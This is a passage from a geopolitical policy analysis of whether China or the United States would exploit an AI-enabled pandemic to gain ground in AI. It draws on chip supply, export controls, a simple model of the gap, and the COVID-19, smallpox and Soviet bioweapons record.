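**Illness and lockdowns.** O'Prey and Teran's fictional pandemic has 850 million cases, equal to about a tenth of the world's population, and about 7% of them end in death. Many AI researchers can work from home and data centres need few people on site, but chip factories need far more. At 98% of capacity, SMIC would need about four years to make up one month's lost output using only its spare 2%. It could catch up sooner by expanding, but lockdowns would delay construction too.

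A pandemic could interrupt Huawei's supply of foreign memory and other parts just as its stockpile runs out. Yet a worldwide interruption might slow American progress more, because American developers are adding chips much faster. Three months of Huawei's 2026 production would add about 8% to China's current stock of computing power, while three months of Nvidia's would add almost 29% to the world's stock, which ChinaTalk puts at the equivalent of 20 million H100s. These figures ignore smaller manufacturers and come from slightly different dates, but the difference is large. Chips already installed would keep working in both countries, so an interruption of a few months would mostly affect later training.

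**Diversion of money and compute.** A government paying for hospitals and vaccines would have less to spend on AI, and companies with negative cash flow could not easily make up the difference. Medical research might use only a small share of the country's chips. If vaccine researchers took the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, a hypothetical figure, that would be less than 2% of China's total. But it could be most of what a single company has for training, and DeepSeek is already taking capacity away from its chatbot. Researchers could do some of the medical work on older chips, which would reduce the effect on the most advanced models.

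**Tighter foreign controls.** The US government can impose export controls quickly and without its allies. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips that took effect within days. Companies need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will take public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

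The rule's effects suggest how much China might lose if it faced further controls in a pandemic. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing capacity could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected the overseas capacity available to Chinese companies to grow from about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Washington has less left to restrict than it had in October, but it still has options. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their limits on selling chip-making equipment to China. The bill could be easier to pass after an outbreak that people associated with AI.

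An AI-enabled pandemic might persuade Chinese leaders that their own companies' models were a danger to the state. According to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), China's 15th Five-Year Plan discusses a system for managing AI risks, and its AI+ policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials could build on these to require approval before a company trained or published a powerful model. Requiring approval for publication would have little effect on how fast companies developed models, but requiring it for training could slow every laboratory at once, including those with enough chips. It is unclear from these plans how frightened the leadership would be, or whether it would put caution ahead of growth. If it did slow its companies down, it could reverse that decision quickly, but it could not quickly end a shortage of memory chips.

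### The effect on the gap

Several of these gains and losses could happen together. A simple formula shows how they would combine. Suppose that the gap is G months before the crisis and the crisis lasts T months. During it, American developers progress at a fraction u of their normal pace and Chinese developers at a fraction r of theirs. The Americans then make uT months' worth of normal progress and the Chinese make rT, so the new gap is

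G + (u − r)T.

The table uses G = 6 and T = 3. All the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What happens for three months | u | r | New gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses and China continues at full pace | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The United States pauses and China slows to half pace | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both countries slow to half pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| The United States continues at full pace and China slows to half pace | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
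| The United States continues at full pace and China speeds up by a quarter | 1 | 1.25 | 5.25 |

In this example, an American pause halves the gap if Chinese companies simply keep to their schedules, without exploiting the pandemic. Even a 25% increase in the pace of Chinese development narrows the gap by much less. An accusation of exploitation would be more plausible if r rose above 1, because Chinese developers would then be progressing faster than before the crisis. But r could also rise above 1 because of defensive acceleration or a breakthrough unrelated to the pandemic. And a company could steal a model while the disease slowed its other work, which would leave r below 1 despite the theft.

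China's chip shortage makes a large rise in r unlikely unless Chinese developers obtain American models or Washington loosens its controls. A fall in r is easier to imagine. If Moonshot released models half as often and its progress slowed in proportion, r would be about one half. The United States would then lose a six-month lead only after pausing for a year, compared with six months if r stayed at 1.

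The formula is unreliable because it assumes that a month of progress means the same thing in both countries and that both return to their normal pace when the crisis ends. A company might make up for delayed research with a burst of releases, but a factory that missed an expansion could produce too few chips for years.

The formula also measures capability, while governments care about what they gain from it. Jackson argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if it suffered less from AI disasters. In his illustration, the runner-up's costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, disasters cost the leader 90 a year, and the runner-up starts a year later. The leader gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so the runner-up's total gain overtakes the leader's after a little over three years. If disasters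 cost the leader only 50 a year, this takes 21 years.

A pandemic that devastated the United States and mostly spared China would have this effect on a large scale. But the virus would probably spread in both countries, and China's advantage would depend more on its hospitals and vaccines than on whether it had exploited the pandemic.

### Why each government might hold back

Beijing would have practical reasons not to exploit a pandemic. Chinese companies use foreign data centres, and the country's chip industry needs foreign memory and equipment. If China held back medicine to extract concessions, the Dutch and Japanese governments could more easily agree to the restrictions that the MATCH Act's supporters want. Foreign customers might also abandon Chinese models, particularly if someone had used one to help make the virus.

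Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm quoted in The Straits Times. If progress were proportional to computing power, which is only approximately true, losing that 30% for a year would set China back 3.6 months under the formula. If exploiting a pandemic gained China three months but provoked such a loss, China would end up further behind than before. But the November rule has already put much of that capacity at risk, and a penalty already in place will not deter Beijing unless Washington offers to lift it for good behaviour or can threaten something worse.

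Fear of retaliation would deter China from a drug embargo more than from stealing model weights, because everyone would notice an embargo, but Beijing might expect a theft to go undetected. If investigators discovered a theft during the pandemic, American officials unsure of the virus's origin might take it as a sign that China was also behind the outbreak. A reckless AI race would also increase the danger of a second engineered virus, and Chinese cities would be as exposed to it as American ones.

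Washington would have to weigh many of the same things. It might need Chinese medical supplies, minerals and data about the virus, and Beijing could withhold them in response to new controls. Allies that saw the United States using the disease for commercial advantage would have less reason to support its restrictions. Stricter controls could also strengthen the Chinese chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and demand that American companies can no longer serve goes to Chinese competitors. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he and others saw the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves".

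Washington would be tempted to use the emergency to pass measures it already wanted. The National Law Review describes the November rule as "long-awaited", but it came just after a scandal at Nvidia that drew attention to how Chinese companies gain access to its chips. The rule addressed the problem the scandal had exposed, so the timing alone does not prove opportunism. Similarly, controls imposed during a pandemic would be easier to defend if investigators had found that someone used the restricted chips to design the virus.

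If each government cared only about the gap, it would want the other to slow down alone. Washington would prefer the 7.5-month gap in the table, where only China slows down, to the six-month gap if both do. Beijing would prefer the three-month gap after an American pause. Both might still prefer to slow down together if they thought continuing at full pace would make another engineered virus much more likely. Each would then need a way to verify that the other had slowed, because a company could stop releasing models but keep training them in secret.

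## What China and other states did during COVID-19

COVID-19 is the closest precedent for the scenario. The virus appeared in China in late 2019, when the country already had an ambitious AI plan and a worsening rivalry with the United States. Over the next three years, China and other governments between them engaged in all five kinds of conduct. Most of the acts that China's critics call exploitation were continuations of plans or disputes from before the outbreak. The main exceptions involve medical research and vaccines, not AI.

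### The "new infrastructure" drive

Of everything China did during the pandemic, its drive to build "new infrastructure" had the most direct connection with AI. On 4 March 2020, six weeks after Wuhan locked down, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest leadership body, called for faster construction of this infrastructure. State television listed seven kinds, including AI, data centres and 5G mobile networks. Tang reported in the South China Morning Post that President Xi Jinping said such spending would top China's response to the economic damage. In late May the government made it the top investment priority in its annual work report, according to Caixin Global (2020).

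The idea of "New Infrastructure" predates COVID-19. Shi, in *Why does the New Infrastructure proposed at the end of 2018 suddenly go viral this year?*, traces it to the December 2018 meeting that set economic policy for 2019 and already named AI. Mo (2020), in *Will "New Infrastructure" Jumpstart China's Economy?*, finds the phrase in a government guideline from July 2015. Dozens of provinces had also announced their 2020 budgets before the March 2020 meeting, and the media then relabelled these plans as a stimulus.

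But the outbreak did speed up work on "new infrastructure". In February 2020 the telecom operator China Unicom said that it and China Telecom would finish 250,000 5G base stations by the end of the third quarter, earlier than planned, and China Services Info attributed the change to COVID-19. *'New infrastructure'* (2022), in the state-run Global Times, says that investment "really took off in 2020". Meinhardt's *China bets on 'new infrastructure'* describes the drive as a new slogan for an existing web of technology programmes, but one that made them a much higher priority.

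The government published no total, so it is harder to establish how much anyone spent. The figures here are all forecasts or pledges. TechNode (2020) reported that a Chinese brokerage expected about 1 trillion yuan ($141 billion) in 2020, but TechNode warned that traditional projects outweighed the new ones. Other analysts, quoted by Meinhardt, expected 10 to 17.5 trillion yuan by 2025. A ministry estimate in BOFIT (2020), a review by a Bank of Finland institute, put the cost of the 5G network alone at roughly 1.2 trillion yuan over 2020–2025. KrASIA reported that Tencent promised 500 billion yuan over five years and Alibaba 200 billion over three.

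Mo compared the provinces' 2020 plans with those for 2019 and found little sign of extra money. The multi-year packages that 19 provinces announced in 2020 totalled 43 trillion yuan, less than the equivalent total for 2019. In places that published annual plans, including Beijing and Shanghai, planned investment rose by only 2%, from 7.31 to 7.45 trillion yuan. Of the 17.6 trillion yuan in public-private projects that the finance ministry tracked, only about 100 billion went to new infrastructure. This count would miss data centres that Tencent or Alibaba paid for themselves, a serious gap because the drive relied heavily on private companies.

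China then built a great deal of digital infrastructure. It had 2.31 million 5G base stations by the end of 2022, 60% of the world's total, according to China Daily. In February 2022 the government announced eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. But The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that the programme encouraged speculative building and left many data centres idle.

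The drive mostly continued earlier work, with some of it sped up to help the economy recover. It doesn't meet the test for exploitation, because building data centres in western China took nothing from other countries and did not impede their response to the disease. The United States later did something comparable with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. Supporters of the Act cited the chip shortage that had developed during the pandemic.

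### Health codes and medical AI

In February 2020 the city of Hangzhou, working with an Alibaba affiliate, introduced a phone app that gave each resident a green, yellow or red code. People with a green code could move around, while those with a yellow or red code had to quarantine. Other cities adopted similar systems within weeks. Brookings Institution president John Allen said in the institution's *Global China* (2020) that China had used surveillance technology to track and restrict its citizens' movements, and was testing autonomous vehicles for delivering medical supplies.

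China's use of health codes to control the disease was defensive acceleration, but officials could also use the codes for other purposes. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The city later punished five officials. They had exploited a pandemic measure against Chinese citizens, which gave China no advantage over other countries.

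The health codes probably did little for Chinese AI. They depended mainly on travel records, location data and questionnaire answers, which simple rules could turn into a colour. Companies gained experience handling such data on a huge scale, which may have helped them build surveillance products. That experience would have been much less useful for building the general models that now define the AI gap.

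Chinese companies also applied AI to the disease itself. Early in 2020 Baidu gave researchers free access to LinearFold, an algorithm that it said could predict the folded structure of the virus's RNA in 27 seconds instead of 55 minutes. The release was cooperative, but it also advertised Baidu's research. Many groups around the world trained models to detect COVID-19 in lung scans, but a Cambridge-led review of 62 such studies in 2021 found that none had produced a model fit for clinical use.

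### Hacking for COVID-19 research

In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with a hacking campaign lasting more than ten years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, they worked partly for their own profit and partly for Chinese intelligence. The department put COVID-19 research in the announcement's full headline, but in the text it alleged only that the men had "probed for vulnerabilities" in the networks of companies developing vaccines, tests and treatments.

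The China Project's *DOJ sanctions two Chinese hackers, accuses China of harboring ‘cyber criminals’* (2020) found four such probes in the indictment, each lasting a day or two. Two of the companies were working on vaccines, one on antiviral drugs and one on testing. The indictment did not allege that the men had stolen any COVID-19 research. Moderna confirmed that the FBI had contacted it about suspected "information reconnaissance activities", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2020). China rejected the accusation. Both men lived in China, out of reach of an American court.

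The United States has made a more serious allegation against Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited in April 2026. It accuses him of hacking on the orders of the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* that Xu told an intelligence officer on about 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network. It alleges that the officer told him three days later to target the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and that Xu later confirmed he had their contents. Xu has repeatedly denied involvement, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*.

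If prosecutors can prove the February instruction, it would be the kind of evidence the test requires, an official order given after the outbreak and aimed at something valuable only because of the outbreak. However, Li and Dong had allegedly been stealing trade secrets for a decade, so the means were not new. The harm is also hard to measure, because copying researchers' emails doesn't stop them from working, but dealing with an intrusion takes time that a university under pressure may not have. If the allegations are true, China exploited the pandemic to get medical research, but they don't suggest that it was after AI.

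Other governments apparently did the same. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers linked to Russian intelligence of targeting vaccine research. In April 2020 the security company FireEye reported that hackers it linked to the Vietnamese government had tried to break into the systems of Wuhan's government and China's emergency ministry. Vietnam had a defensive reason to want the information, because it borders China and Beijing was not telling its neighbours everything it knew.

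### The genome and the search for the origin

Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January 2020. The next day, the National Health Commission told laboratories in a confidential notice not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai made the sequence public on 11 January through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the following day. Documents that a US House committee released in 2024 indicate that another Chinese scientist had submitted a nearly complete sequence to an American database on 28 December, but the database did not publish it because the submission lacked some technical information.

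By delaying the release of the virus's genome, China concealed information that other countries needed to develop tests and vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after the release. The Associated Press, which obtained internal documents and recordings of World Health Organization (WHO) meetings, attributed the delay to strict information controls and competition within China's public health system. Neither explanation involves a plan to gain an advantage over other countries.

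In May 2020, analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security argued that China had hidden the severity of the outbreak so that it could stock up on medical supplies, citing unusual changes in Chinese imports and exports. If they were right, China exploited the outbreak as well as concealing it. Chinese customs did report imports of about two billion masks between 24 January and the end of February. But the Wuhan lockdown had made the emergency public on 23 January, and any country with the largest known outbreak would have bought masks. The trade figures fit stockpiling that began after the emergency was public at least as well as they fit a deception planned in advance.

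China continued to conceal information long after doing so could have served that purpose. A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 had difficulty getting raw data on early cases, and in July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of the inquiry. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories.

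China also penalised at least one country that called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. After Australia did so in April 2020, China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. China then imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and, later, of more than 100% on wine. China had opened its anti-dumping investigation into barley in 2018, so part of the dispute predated the pandemic. Even so, the timing and the ambassador's comments suggest that China was using trade to discourage an inquiry.

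Officials outside China can also have reasons to hide information about an outbreak's origin. David Morens, a former senior adviser at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2026. CBS News' *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme* reports that he and two others agreed to use his private email account to evade public records laws when discussing the origin of COVID-19 and a cancelled grant for research on bat coronaviruses. The grant had partly funded the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Morens was one official breaking his own government's rules, whereas China's restrictions were government policy.

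### Masks and vaccines

China soon went from buying masks to supplying them. According to its customs authority, it exported 224 billion masks between March and December 2020, or nearly 40 for every person outside China. Most were sold commercially, and the smaller number it donated received heavy publicity. Allen called this "mask diplomacy" and said that no other country was doing anything similar on that scale.

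The known conditions were usually requests for praise. In April 2020 the German interior ministry confirmed that Chinese diplomats had asked officials to make positive public statements about China's handling of the virus. The president of Wisconsin's state senate said the Chinese consulate in Chicago had asked him to sponsor a resolution commending China. Beijing was trying to benefit from the crisis, but it does not seem to have made supplies conditional on either request being met.

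Vaccines gave China more leverage because poorer countries had few alternatives for much of 2021. In June 2021 Ukraine signed a statement at the UN Human Rights Council calling for access to Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. It withdrew its name two days later. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that China had threatened to withhold at least 500,000 vaccine doses unless it did so. If their anonymous account is accurate, this is the clearest example of China exploiting the pandemic, because it used Ukraine's need for vaccines to get something it wanted on an unrelated matter.

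Other cases are less certain. Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, said in 2021 that intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it broke off relations with Taipei. China denied making such an offer, and the intermediaries may have had no authority to speak for it. During a visit to Beijing in February 2021, Brazil's communications minister asked Huawei executives for help obtaining vaccines. About two weeks later, his government published rules for a 5G auction that did not exclude Huawei. The New York Times reported this sequence of events but could not establish that the request had led to the rules.

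The Brazilian case is the most relevant to technology, but it involved mobile networks and a request from a Brazilian. None of these reported conditions involved chips, export controls or AI. China supplied vaccines to more than 100 countries, so a handful of suspicious cases suggests that such conditions were unusual, unless most stayed secret.

### Hong Kong, India and the South China Sea

Several of China's territorial and political disputes worsened in the spring of 2020, while other governments were dealing with their first wave of infections. Some analysts concluded that Beijing was taking advantage of the distraction, but others thought these were existing trends that would have continued without the pandemic.

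**Hong Kong.** On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong, which the authorities then used to suppress the opposition. The pandemic made the law easier to impose because, by the spring of 2020, health rules prohibited large gatherings. A year earlier, huge crowds had protested against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. But Beijing would probably have acted even without the pandemic, though perhaps later and against more resistance. The Hong Kong government had tried to pass security legislation in 2003, and in October 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for stronger national security laws for the city.

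The postponement of the city's elections is more suspicious. On 31 July 2020 the Hong Kong government delayed them by a year, citing the virus, when the opposition was hoping to win a majority. The city was recording more than 100 cases a day, and dozens of governments had postponed elections that year. But Beijing used the delay to rewrite the electoral rules, and when the vote was held in December 2021, only candidates the authorities considered patriots could stand. Whatever the motive for the delay, Beijing used a health measure to gain a political advantage it might not have had otherwise.

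**India.** On 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. Indian media reported that India had delayed a military exercise in the area because of COVID-19, which may have given Chinese troops an opening to move forward. But tensions between the two countries predated the pandemic. Their armies had a long standoff in 2017, and in 2019 India completed a strategic road near the border and changed the legal status of Ladakh, where the clash took place, a change China objected to.

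**The South China Sea.** In April 2020, a Chinese coast guard ship sank a Vietnamese fishing boat, and a Chinese survey ship operated near a drilling vessel working for Malaysia. That month Beijing also created two administrative districts to govern islands that other countries claim. At the time, an outbreak was keeping the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in port in Guam. However, China had taken similar steps before the pandemic. The same survey ship spent months in waters claimed by Vietnam in 2019, and the new districts belong to a city government that China set up in 2012.

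China kept up its pressure on the Philippines and India after governments had recovered from the pandemic. In the South China Sea the pressure increased, and Chinese ships repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine vessels in 2023 and 2024. The standoff with India lasted until the two countries agreed on patrols in October 2024. If China had mainly been exploiting the pandemic, its pressure should have eased once other governments were no longer distracted. Both cases therefore fit a long-term trend better than a brief opportunity, although China could have seized an opportunity in 2020 and then defended what it had gained.

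China's motives may also have been partly defensive. If the government feared looking weak after the outbreak in Wuhan, it had a reason to react strongly to challenges it might once have ignored. Defensiveness and opportunism would lead to the same cluster of incidents, so we can't distinguish them by timing alone. *U.S. Strategic Competition with China* (Heath, 2021), a review of RAND research, described the pandemic as an occasion for the United States and China to trade accusations and compete for influence.

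### What the United States and others did

On 15 May 2020, after COVID-19 had killed more than 80,000 Americans, the US government tightened its restrictions on Huawei. The new rule required foreign manufacturers using American tools or software to get a licence before supplying Huawei with chips it had designed. This directly damaged China's AI programme, because TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made Huawei's AI chips. If Beijing had introduced an equivalent measure against an American company that month, people in Washington might well have called it opportunistic.

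By the same test that applies to China, the US action against Huawei during the pandemic was a continuation of earlier policy. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and Reuters reported that November that officials were considering expanding the rules on foreign-made products. The administration would probably have acted without the pandemic.

The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods by late April 2020. France and Germany blocked exports of masks in March, even to other members of the European Union. In early April, 3M said the Trump administration had asked it to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America, and the company warned that stopping would have humanitarian consequences. These governments were mostly trying to protect their own hospitals, not to gain on rivals,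 but they left other countries worse off. The same is true of China's purchases of masks in January and February, so if those purchases count as exploitation, the export bans do too.

Wealthy countries then bought up most of the early vaccine supply. Canada ordered enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. In January 2021 the head of the WHO said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25. The United States held on to tens of millions of doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which its regulator had not authorised, until it announced in late April that it would share up to 60 million. It later donated more than 600 million doses of various vaccines, more than any other country. But the early hoarding had made it easier for China to pressure countries such as Ukraine and Brazil, which had few other sources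 of vaccine.

The clearest American example of exploitation is a covert campaign that Reuters revealed in June 2024. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the US military used fake social media accounts to spread doubts about Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 Twitter accounts that posed as Filipinos, and found that the military had also told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin. The military wanted to counter China's influence. Chinese officials had been spreading falsehoods of their own, including the suggestion that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan.

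The campaign put gaining an advantage over a rival ahead of the common response to the pandemic. Sinovac's vaccine, made in China, was the first that most Filipinos could get, and the Philippines had one of the lowest vaccination rates in Southeast Asia. No one knows how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. The evidence for the campaign is stronger than the evidence for China's threat to Ukraine, because Reuters spoke to many former officials and contractors, and later reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged the messages in a letter to the Philippine government. Both cases suggest that when a disease makes something scarce and valuable, rival governments will be tempted to use it against each other.

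### Whether China's AI position improved

The evidence most favourable to China concerns computing power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, estimates China's and the world's total computing power, mainly from shipments of servers and AI chips over the previous six years. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) reports that China's total grew by 55% in 2020, compared with 39% worldwide. The figures for 2021 come from the 2022 edition, and those for 2019 follow from the growth rates. Computing power is given in exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.

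| Year | China | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87 | 309 | 28% |
| 2020 | 135 | 429 | 31% |
| 2021 | 202 | 615 | 33% |

China had about 14 exaflops more in 2020, the pandemic's first year, than the roughly 121 it would have had if its share had stayed at its 2019 level. We could attribute all of that gain to COVID-19 only if we knew that the share was not already rising. China had also controlled the virus domestically by the spring of 2020, and it was the only major economy to grow that year. Factories and builders that went back to work early could have produced the gain without any government trying to exploit the pandemic.

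The estimates are also uncertain. China's State Council published an industry ministry figure of 180 exaflops for the end of 2022, which is lower than CAICT's figure for a year earlier and suggests that the two used different definitions. Much of the total was ordinary computing for websites and businesses, though AI computing had passed 40% of China's total in 2020. By the end of 2021, China was operating almost 20 AI computing centres and building more than 20 others.

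The extra capacity didn't give China a lead in AI. OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most capable language model, in mid-2020, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 took Chinese companies by surprise. In Yicai Global's *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say*, a researcher at a Chinese government institute said the country had more very large data centres than the United States but less computing power. Another building boom followed in 2023 and 2024, which Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* attributes to generative AI and to a property slump after 2020 that left investors looking for new sources of growth. Many of those facilities became outdated before they were fully operational.

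According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put 2.4 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2020, and 3.1 times as much in 2021. The Chinese government contributed to this gap. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and over the next two years it fined and restricted many of the technology companies that its own infrastructure drive depended on. In 2022 its lockdowns closed much of Shanghai for two months. A government determined to use the pandemic to overtake the United States in AI would have had good reason to avoid or postpone both the crackdown and the lockdowns.

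Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, so it can't show whether the gap grew or shrank between 2019 and 2022. Heath's review of RAND research, mostly from before mid-2020, found that the United States had a modest lead in AI because of its advantage in chips. Chips were still the main constraint on Chinese AI six years later. If the pandemic improved China's relative position, the improvement was too small to distinguish from other changes in the same period.

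### How an AI-made virus would be a different test

In 2020 nobody was asking American companies to stop developing AI, so China never had to decide whether to continue while a competitor paused, which is the central choice in the scenario. Its conduct during COVID-19 is better evidence of how it would handle samples, medicine and blame than of how it would handle a temporary advantage in AI.

AI is also worth far more to both governments now than it was in early 2020. Vaccine research was then the most useful thing to steal from an American laboratory, and prosecutors allege that Chinese intelligence was trying to steal it within weeks of the Wuhan lockdown. In an AI-enabled pandemic, the model that enabled it might be a more valuable target than vaccine research. If the allegations against Xu are true, an intelligence service can redirect its hackers within weeks, and American AI companies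 would have to expect similar attempts.

COVID-19 began in China, which gave Chinese officials a strong reason to hide information about its origin. An AI-made virus could appear anywhere. If its designer had used an American model, the most important evidence would be the model developer's records, and an American company and its government would face the pressure to withhold them. China would then be among the countries demanding an inquiry. If the model were Chinese, Beijing's conduct since 2020 suggests that investigators would wait a long time for the developer's records, even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

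Delay could also do more harm. After the genome became public, it took about 11 months for the first fully tested vaccines to reach patients, so a week's delay at the start was a small part of the total. If AI tools cut that time to three months, the same week would be a much larger part. A deadlier virus would increase the harm further, and someone who had designed one virus might release another while governments were still arguing about the first.

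Fear might also make governments more cooperative. The United States and China could blame each other for COVID-19 without believing that the other's laboratories might soon produce something worse. After an AI-made virus, each would have reason to worry about what people could do with the other's models, and each would need information from the other to do much about it.

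## Earlier epidemics: smallpox, SARS and Ebola

Before COVID-19, rival governments sometimes worked together well against disease. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both helped eradicate smallpox. China and the United States expanded their joint health work after SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, and both sent help to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015. These epidemics did not involve AI, but they offer evidence about when a government will cooperate with a rival, hide what it is doing, or do both.

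### The Soviet offer on smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that the organization eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine. It had a practical reason to want eradication. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, the country had stopped transmission at home in 1936 but still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, because the disease kept arriving from Afghanistan and Iran.

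Moscow also wanted influence. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes the proposal as a bid to take the initiative from the United States, which was paying for much of a WHO malaria campaign that had no role for Soviet experts. American delegates responded coolly, and for several years the smallpox programme had five staff and at most $200,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson backed it only in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. One American official promoted health aid to a domestic audience as a tool that could "penetrate any Iron or Bamboo curtain". Both governments hoped to gain from the smallpox campaign, but neither exploited it, because neither gained at the expense of the common effort.

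*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, reports that the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979, while the United States gave more than 190 million. Donors gave another 465 million doses through the WHO. Of these, 298 million were Soviet and 2.4 million American, according to *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme*. In total, the Soviet Union gave about 1.7 billion doses, more than 80% of the doses in these counts.

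Measured in dollars, the Soviet share looks much smaller. The official accounts for 1967–1979 credit the United States with $25 million and the Soviet Union with $8.8 million. But donors set the value of their own vaccine, at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost an estimated $30–40. At that cost, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would have been worth $51–68 million.

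Donald Henderson, the American who ran the campaign from Geneva, depended on this vaccine and took care not to embarrass its suppliers. When a few Soviet batches failed the WHO's quality tests before 1971, he and Soviet officials dealt with the problem privately, and the quality improved. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of field samples. Some scientists from the two countries had already worked together against polio. The history website Bunk recounts how the American virologist Albert Sabin and his Soviet counterpart Mikhail Chumakov visited each other's countries for this work in 1956.

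Manela attributes the partnership partly to political leaders' lack of interest. Once they had approved the campaign, they mostly left it to mid-level officials who shared a scientific outlook. The WHO could also take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* adds that both governments were looking for practical uses of détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. Manela warns that Henderson may have overstated how smoothly the collaboration went. Henderson also co-wrote the official history, but its vaccine figures are less open to this doubt than his memories of working with Soviet colleagues.

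### The weapons programme behind the vaccine

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists smallpox among the agents the Soviet Union had turned into weapons by the early 1970s. On 10 April 1972 the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971.

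The programme violated the treaty from March 1975, when it came into force. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, among them at least seven plants that together could start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Washington and Moscow had made cheating easier by dropping Britain's proposal for on-site verification when they negotiated the treaty's final text.

The evidence that this programme existed is very strong. Soviet leaders discussed it in Politburo documents from 1986 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted to it in 1992. The details are less certain. Zilinskas notes that documents from the time of the 1971 decision remain classified, and that most of what outsiders know comes from scientists at Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the highest level.

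The most dramatic claims about smallpox come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. He has also said that in 1967 a Soviet medical team helping to fight smallpox in India brought back the strain that the military later used in its weapon.

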